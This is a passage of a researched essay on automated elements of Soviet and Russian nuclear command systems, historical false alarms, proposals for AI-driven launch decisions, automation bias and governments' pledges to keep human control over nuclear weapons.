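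Nikolai Sokov, a former Soviet and Russian diplomat, supports part of Yeltsin's account. He wrote in 1997 that the computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the system activated automatically all the way up to the briefcase. The alert level returned to normal within minutes, and the alarm reportedly never reached the launch crews. Ten years after the launch, PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* also described an alarm that seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command, but noted that Russia had never officially disclosed the details.

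These accounts often fail to separate the claim that a warning appeared on the terminals from the claim that the president used his terminal to confer. Sokov could be right that the warning appeared even if Yeltsin invented the conferring. Podvig doubts both claims. He told Russia Matters that the alarm probably reached the command center of the early-warning army but was highly unlikely to have reached Yeltsin.

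Even if the leaders did hold a conference call over Kavkaz, Podvig says the most they could have done under the standard procedure was issue what he calls the preliminary command, which does not launch any missiles. No account of the incident suggests that they issued it. Podvig also argues that the Russian system was not designed to respond to a single missile. When asked to rate the danger, he gave it 3 out of 10.

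Podvig's explanation seems more likely than Yeltsin's because it accounts for the lack of witnesses. Its weak point is the demonstration, since the only evidence for it is one private message. Either way, the incident is poor evidence of how a leader behaves with minutes to decide, because it is unclear whether any leader was making a decision.

The mistake was probably clerical. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice gave a window of several weeks instead of a launch time, and it apparently never reached the radar operators. The rocket was also much larger than any previously launched from the site. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

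### Computers that reported attacks

Soviet warning computers had given false alarms before. The best-known case occurred on the night of 26 September 1983 at Serpukhov-15, the command center for the early-warning satellites. The satellite system had formally entered service nine months earlier. Its computer reported a missile launch from the United States and, a few minutes later, several more, enough to trigger a "missile attack" warning.

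The duty officer was Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov. His crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. But the operators could look at the picture from the satellite's sensors, and it did not confirm a launch. Petrov reported to the next-higher command center that he judged the alarm false. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

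The picture is slightly puzzling because Ryabikhin says the designers dropped the visual channel they had planned. They may have kept it as a check for the operators and removed it only from the formal assessment, which the computer made by itself.

Petrov had other reasons for doubt. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year, and he did not expect the United States to start a war with only a few missiles. He also knew that the system was new and had produced false alarms before. The computer had classified the signal without any of this information, which Petrov used to judge whether the warning was plausible.

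Popular accounts credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war, and Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses the alarm as a case study of "near nuclear use". Podvig considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. Petrov was not the last check, since the computer's alarm had apparently gone automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff's central command post, and his assessment followed. Officers at the early-warning army and the Air Defense Forces would also have evaluated the alarm. Such alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly, and there is no evidence that anyone there was preparing to act on this one.

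Podvig also argues that even if the General Staff had believed the alarm, it would only have had the preliminary command issued and then waited for explosions, which would not have come. This argument depends on his view that Moscow did not plan to launch on warning. If he is wrong, the officers above Petrov mattered a great deal, although they would still have had the radars, which would have detected nothing.

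*Putin's nuclear briefcase shown off by Russian state media on China trip* (Cole, 2026) quotes a 2014 newspaper interview with Valentin Golubkov, who helped develop the Cheget. He said that American missiles in Europe at the time would have needed only five minutes to reach the Soviet Union, and that the leaders had to authorize a retaliatory strike within those five minutes. This is compatible with Podvig's account, because leaders who expect to die need to give their permission early even if the missiles leave later. But it also means that Kazbek's designers wanted leaders to give that permission quickly, and a false alarm could prompt them to give it.

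A much less famous alarm occurred in January 1978, when a senior party official was visiting an early-warning radar in the Soviet Far East. To show him how the system worked, the unit's commander ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The training data showed a missile attack from China, and the resulting alarm went to every higher command center, including the General Staff's. The early-warning army cancelled it about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979 a computer made a similar error when it treated the trajectory of an American missile, meant for calibration, as real.

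Podvig notes that neither alarm set the retaliatory procedure in motion. Still, the 1978 case weakens the idea that the layers above a warning site would catch an error quickly. The commander needed to make a telephone call. A better detection algorithm would not have helped, because the computer had worked correctly on the data it received.

Yarynich reports that in the mid-1970s a technical fault generated a false order to go on combat alert and sent it automatically to the missile forces' command posts, from the central post down to the divisions. Of about thirty command centers, one division obeyed and put its unit on alert. The others recognized the order as a mistake and ignored it. The order was a preliminary command in Yarynich's sense, not Podvig's, so the fault brought nobody close to launching a missile.

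It is reassuring that so many officers refused a faulty order, but their refusal might alarm a planner who needs every division to respond within minutes, since officers who ignore a false order could also ignore a real one. Signal-A reduces that risk for launch orders because it does not depend on the crews at intermediate posts, but this also means those crews can no longer stop a mistake by doing nothing.

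### The briefcase on television

Yeltsin's 1995 announcement was an early example of a Russian leader using the Cheget for publicity. When he had heart surgery in 1996, his staff made a show of him taking the briefcase back from his prime minister as soon as he woke from the anesthetic. Putin has told journalists about his training with the Cheget, according to Tsypkin.

The latest appearance was on 18 November 2026, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen, China. Yevgeny Popov, who works for Russian state television and sits in parliament, approached a naval officer carrying a black case and asked if it was the nuclear briefcase. The officer said yes. Cole wrote in Newsweek that nobody had independently confirmed the officer's claim and that the Kremlin might have staged the exchange. Putin was about to meet Xi Jinping and Donald Trump, with nuclear proliferation on the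 agenda. Russian media had shown officers with similar cases on Putin's visit to Beijing in October 2023.

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said the briefcase had always traveled with the president and blamed the headlines on "some inexperienced reporter", according to Meduza's *Kremlin scoffs at headlines over Putin's routine travel with nuclear briefcase* (2026). Popov, however, has worked for the state broadcaster since 2000. Peskov is probably right that the briefcase's presence was routine, but it is less routine for an officer to identify it on camera. The clip is some evidence that Moscow likes people to think about the briefcase, but it doesn't show how the device works or what condition it is in.

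The Cheget's history is disputed. Meduza dates the first briefcases to 1984 and names Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, as the first leader accompanied by officers carrying one. That date would shorten the unexplained gap between the end of Kazbek's development and the briefcase's entry into service.

### How complete is the record?

Podvig writes that documentary evidence about Soviet nuclear accidents is "virtually nonexistent". Most of what he knows comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories, often by people describing their own service. These sources can be wrong about simple facts. One semi-official history, for example, wrongly dates the 1983 satellite alarm to July.

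He is nevertheless fairly confident that the most serious incidents are known. Some took a long time to become public, which is a reason to be less confident. His source for the 1978 alarm is a Russian history published in 2003, 25 years later, and Yarynich's account of the mistaken alert order appeared the same year. Details of the coup came out sooner because prosecutors took testimony and then wrote a book. Podvig's list contains no warning error after 1995. Russia may have had no serious ones since then, or it may have kept them secret. If an error in 2010 took as long to come out as the 1978 alarm, it would become public around 2035.

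Secrecy also makes it difficult for outsiders to know whether the military learned anything. An officer at one radar site may never have heard what went wrong at another. Podvig says some learning may have happened internally.

All the known cases ended without a launch, but the reasons Podvig gives for this may not last. Operators distrusted their equipment because it often failed, so they would be more likely to believe the rare false alarms of a more reliable system. They also expected any nuclear war to follow a long crisis or a conventional war, which made a sudden alarm easy to dismiss. Podvig considers American-Russian hostility more intense now than at any time since the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. An officer who saw a few missiles on the screen today would have less reason than Petrov did to assume the computer was wrong.

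## Arguments and experiments on automating nuclear decisions

A state can automate any of three tasks in its nuclear forces: judging whether an attack is under way, sending an order to the weapons, or deciding to launch. The satellites and computers that feed the Krokus terminals automate much of the first task, and Kazbek automates the second. Perimeter detects explosions and broadcasts an order but, by most insiders' accounts, leaves the launch decision to a crew.

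Machines that carry orders are the least controversial, because the minutes they save are minutes in which leaders can think. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review that the government partly declassified in 2015, Soviet leaders facing a surprise attack would usually have had no more than ten minutes to decide. In exercises, some silo missiles launched within three minutes of receiving the order. But a shorter procedure also has fewer steps at which somebody can stop an accident, as Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*

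Time pressure can reduce the number of people involved in a decision even without automation. The board believed that the General Secretary alone could order a launch when time was shortest, but Podvig is almost certain this was impossible.

### VRYAN, a computer that scored Soviet strength

The Soviet Union also used a computer to judge how likely an American attack was. The KGB developed the system, called VRYAN (a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack"), in the mid-1970s and put it into use in 1979. It compared the overall strength of the two countries rather than looking for missiles, because the analysts assumed that a United States with decisive superiority might be tempted to strike first.

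The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board described a program with 40,000 weighted data elements, reportedly based on the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data. The program fixed American power at 100 and scored Soviet power relative to it. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60, would have preferred 70, and regarded 40 as a critical threshold. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45.

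The Politburo, the top party leadership, is said to have received monthly reports based on VRYAN. It is unclear what would have happened if the score had fallen below 40. One sentence in the declassified text describes a preemptive Soviet attack within a few weeks, but its beginning is deleted, so the text doesn't show who made the claim. VRYAN was apparently not tied to any military operational plans, and the board had no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores.

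Horowitz and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which intelligence officers tended to submit information that matched their leaders' fears, and VRYAN turned it into a number. Most of the leaders had trained as engineers and may have trusted a number more than an analyst's opinion.

The low score may still have been reasonable. American simulations of a similar model suggested that Soviet forces that survived a surprise attack could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads they needed. The premise that a stronger United States would attack was weaker, and people had supplied it before the computer ran.

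VRYAN's importance depends on how frightened Soviet leaders were in 1983. The board thought the fear was genuine, but American intelligence had dismissed it as propaganda in its 1984 estimates. Historians have also disagreed about it, as the National Security Archive (2015) noted when it published the review.

### The proposal for an American "dead hand"

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*, the American deterrence writers Lowther and McGiffin (2019) make the best-known case for automating the decision itself. They argue that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could leave a president at most six minutes to respond to an attack. They say the United States could build forces that survive a first strike, plan to strike first, or put missiles close to its adversaries so that they feel the same pressure and negotiate. Their fourth option is an artificial intelligence system that would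 detect an attack, then select and direct a response from those the president had chosen in advance.

Lowther and McGiffin say this would go well beyond Perimeter, because the system would choose a response based on its own assessment of the "inbound threat". It would apparently also lack Perimeter's most important safeguard, the requirement to detect explosions on the ground. A system that reacts to inbound weapons would automate launch on warning, so it could respond to a false alarm that would not trigger Perimeter.

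The article is more tentative than its title. Lowther and McGiffin concede that AI "is no panacea" and that a machine cannot learn nuclear war by repetition, the way a machine learned the board game Go. They say they care more about getting Washington to face the shrinking decision time than about which option it picks.

The proposal draws on an argument about commitment that the economist Thomas Schelling developed in the 1960s. Carrying out a nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed opponent may be irrational, since it invites destruction in return, so the opponent may not believe the threat. Schelling compared such a confrontation to a game of chicken between two drivers. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the car wins, because only the other driver can still swerve. An automatic launch system could make a nuclear threat believable in the same way, because a computer would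 carry it out regardless of the expected retaliation unless someone programmed it to take that into account.

Giving up control can deter an adversary only if the adversary can see that it has been given up. Automation resides in software, and Horowitz and colleagues note that a government may have no way to show an adversary what its software will do. It would then have given up its own flexibility without gaining any deterrence. Perimeter could not have worked as a commitment because Moscow kept it secret. In 1990, five years after Perimeter went on duty, the American board still wrote that without the leaders' authorization the Soviet arsenal "would probably sit by, helpless".

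### False data and misplaced trust

In *Whither Skynet?*, a reply to Lowther and McGiffin, O'Brien (2019) disputes their claim that new weapons leave so little time to respond. Over long distances a hypersonic glide vehicle is slower than an ordinary ballistic missile, he writes, and submarines with cruise missiles have threatened Washington for decades. American missile submarines at sea would survive a surprise attack anyway. To protect the ability to retaliate without giving the decision to a machine, he suggests more mobile command posts, a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, or letters of last resort, the sealed instructions that a submarine commander opens if the government has been destroyed.

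O'Brien also objects that the data in a war would be unreliable. Both players in Go can see every piece, but an enemy in a war plants false information and attacks the sensors and communication links. AI systems have become far more capable since he wrote, so his doubt that a computer could cope with ambiguity is less convincing now, but deliberate deception is still a problem. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate even the most advanced systems. There are also no records of a real preemptive nuclear attack on which to train or test a warning system.

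Keeping a person in charge is less of a safeguard if that person defers to the machine, a tendency Horowitz and colleagues call automation bias. In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automated system missed problems it did not flag, and followed it when their training suggested danger. In Iraq in 2003, American crews operating Patriot air defense missiles had the final say on firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radars and shot down two friendly aircraft.

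A display can worsen automation bias by showing a conclusion instead of the measurement behind it. In the 1983 Petrov incident, the computer displayed "missile strike" when the satellite had measured a flash. Horowitz and his coauthors suggest that showing operators the measurement would reduce the bias, although the operators would then need time to interpret it.

The false alarms of June 1980 show how American officers behaved when a computer was wrong. Podvig reconstructed them from declassified documents in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). NORAD, which collected all the warning data, continuously sent the other command centers messages with the number of incoming missiles, to check that the circuits worked. Then a 47-cent chip began inserting the digit 2 into these messages at random.

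At 2:25 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, but false numbers kept appearing. At 2:49 an officer at the Pentagon called a higher-level conference, even though by one account staff at every command post were already convinced that the data were wrong. An airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The conference ended at 2:57.

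The false numbers returned three days later, while NORAD was trying to reproduce the error. Strategic Air Command sent its crews to their aircraft again and continued the alert for 13 minutes after the other centers had ended their conference.

Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers could see satellite and radar data that showed no attack, yet they gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers because their procedures required it. He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment by a sophisticated AI. Calling NORAD might not have helped if NORAD did not know how the software had reached its assessment.

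He may judge the officers a little too harshly, since they did conclude that the attack warning was false and took only reversible steps. They could do so because some of their data came straight from the sensors, bypassing the faulty chip. An officer who saw only a machine's conclusion would be a much weaker safeguard.

The alarms also show that a communications fault can look like a mistake in judging an attack. NORAD's sensors correctly detected no missiles, but the equipment that relayed their data falsely reported thousands. Kazbek is also a communications system, and a similar fault caused the false Soviet alert order of the mid-1970s.

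### Does automation make a nuclear threat more believable?

There is almost no historical evidence on whether automated threats work, so Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, ran three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. Respondents first read a vague warning from Putin telling NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. They then read an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO had done so. Putin controls the launch in one version of the threat, while in the other Russia's AI launches automatically if its warning systems detect NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

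Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, a measure of the threat's credibility, and said whether they would support crossing it, a measure of its effectiveness. In the two public samples, each person read one of the explicit versions, while the members of Parliament read both in random order. The second and third experiments left out a sentence stating that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. The table compares the automated threat with the one under Putin's control.

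| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 percentage points higher | Higher | 0.56 points higher, not significant |
| Support for crossing Putin's line | Lower | Lower, not significant | Lower by 0.18 on a 7-point scale |
| Perceived risk of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | 1.61 points higher, not significant |

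Making the threat explicit had a more consistent effect than automating it. In the first experiment, 35 percent of respondents thought nuclear use likely after the vague warning and 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing the line fell from 54 to 45 percent. The members of Parliament, on average, put the chance of nuclear use at 34.3 percent after the vague warning, 38.5 percent when Putin controlled the launch and 39.1 percent when a machine did.

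Automation hardly changed how likely the politicians thought a launch was, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they expected backing down to be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations differ somewhat from the steering-wheel argument, in which automation deters by making a launch seem more likely.

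The experiments also leave out the difficulty of proving that the machine is on. Respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed it, while a real government might have to guess. Answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding in a crisis, with cities at risk and advisers and allies arguing. Few members of Parliament would ever make that decision. The results don't show that a leader would give up control of a launch to gain a few points of credibility, and Schwartz and Horowitz don't recommend that any state do so.

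The results provide little evidence about Perimeter itself, because the imaginary Russian system protects a conquest and fires before any nuclear explosion, whereas Perimeter exists to retaliate after one.

### Perimeter in writing about AI

Writers on AI risk often cite Perimeter as a warning about machines that nobody can stop. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of many AI systems interacting, describes Perimeter's "automatic and largely irrevocable nature" and says there would be little chance to override it once it was triggered.

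This does not match the accounts of Yarynich and Podvig, in which a crew has to give the order. After that the process is probably irrevocable, but so is an ordinary missile launch. The description is closer to the countdown version that Soviet planners dropped because it might be impossible to stop.

The general lesson that an irreversible commitment may lead to disaster still holds, but Perimeter is a poor example of it because the planners recognized the danger and designed the system to avoid it. If Khalin is right that the modernized system has an automatic mode, the description fits today's Perimeter better than the Soviet one.

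The same case study also cites one of the Patriot accidents, in which the operators had a minute to override the system but trusted it instead. That example is sounder because the Army investigated the accidents and found the same problem.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* calls the "dead hand" a precedent for automating launch decisions. That claim is too strong for the Soviet version, for the same reason. The same passage suggests that automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. The Soviet case supports this suggestion, since Moscow built Perimeter because it feared losing its ability to retaliate. Horowitz and colleagues also expect insecure states to accept more risk from automation.

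### What governments have promised

The United States, Russia, China, France and Britain have all endorsed human control over nuclear weapons in some form. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows that their wording varies considerably.

The United States, Britain and France made the broadest promise at the 2022 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. They promised to keep human control and involvement "for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use, which covers both the warning before a decision and the execution after it. Russia has not made this promise. Kazbek would comply with it, since people send the authorization and act on it, but an automatic Perimeter would not. Even a Perimeter with a crew might not comply, because silo missiles launch on the broadcast without any action by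 their own crews.

In its May 2026 report for that year's treaty review, the Trump administration said it would keep a human in the loop "in all cases" for informing and executing the president's decisions. Lowther and McGiffin's proposed system would break that promise, because software would assess the attack and select the response.

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Their statement covers only the decision, so it would allow both Kazbek and a Perimeter with a crew. It might even allow an automatic Perimeter, because a leader who switches the system on has made a decision of a kind, and the statement doesn't specify how close to the launch a person has to decide. India's promise of February 2026, that nuclear decisions "will remain under human control", doesn't specify this either.

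Russia has avoided shared wording on human control. In December 2024, commenting on a United Nations resolution about military AI, it called human control of weapons "an important constraint" but opposed putting the term "meaningful human control" into international agreements, arguing that international law does not define it. In its report to the 2026 treaty review, Russia said that human judgment plays "a decisive role" in the nuclear field, with strict oversight by the highest military and political leaders. This describes what Russia says it already does and does not prohibit Kazbek or Perimeter. Kazbek fits the description well, but Perimeter fits it only if permission given in advance counts as oversight.

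Definitions would not settle every case. Under the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, a weapon has a human in the loop if an operator must select and authorize the specific targets. Perimeter's crew authorizes a launch, but no published account describes it choosing targets. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found limited clarity on both the key terms and national positions. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association knew of no active talks among the major nuclear powers on putting the principle of human control into practice. Its paper *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* called the principle necessary but "woefully insufficient".

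Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to pursue dialogue on nuclear risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026), which cited China's Foreign Ministry. They also committed to "strategic stability", The Straits Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026). Neither commitment would restrict Kazbek or Perimeter. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) called the agreements modest and noted that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had expired in February.

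Any agreement on automation would be harder to check than a limit on missiles, because inspectors can count missiles but could not easily tell whether the software in a Russian bunker was set to wait for the crew to act.
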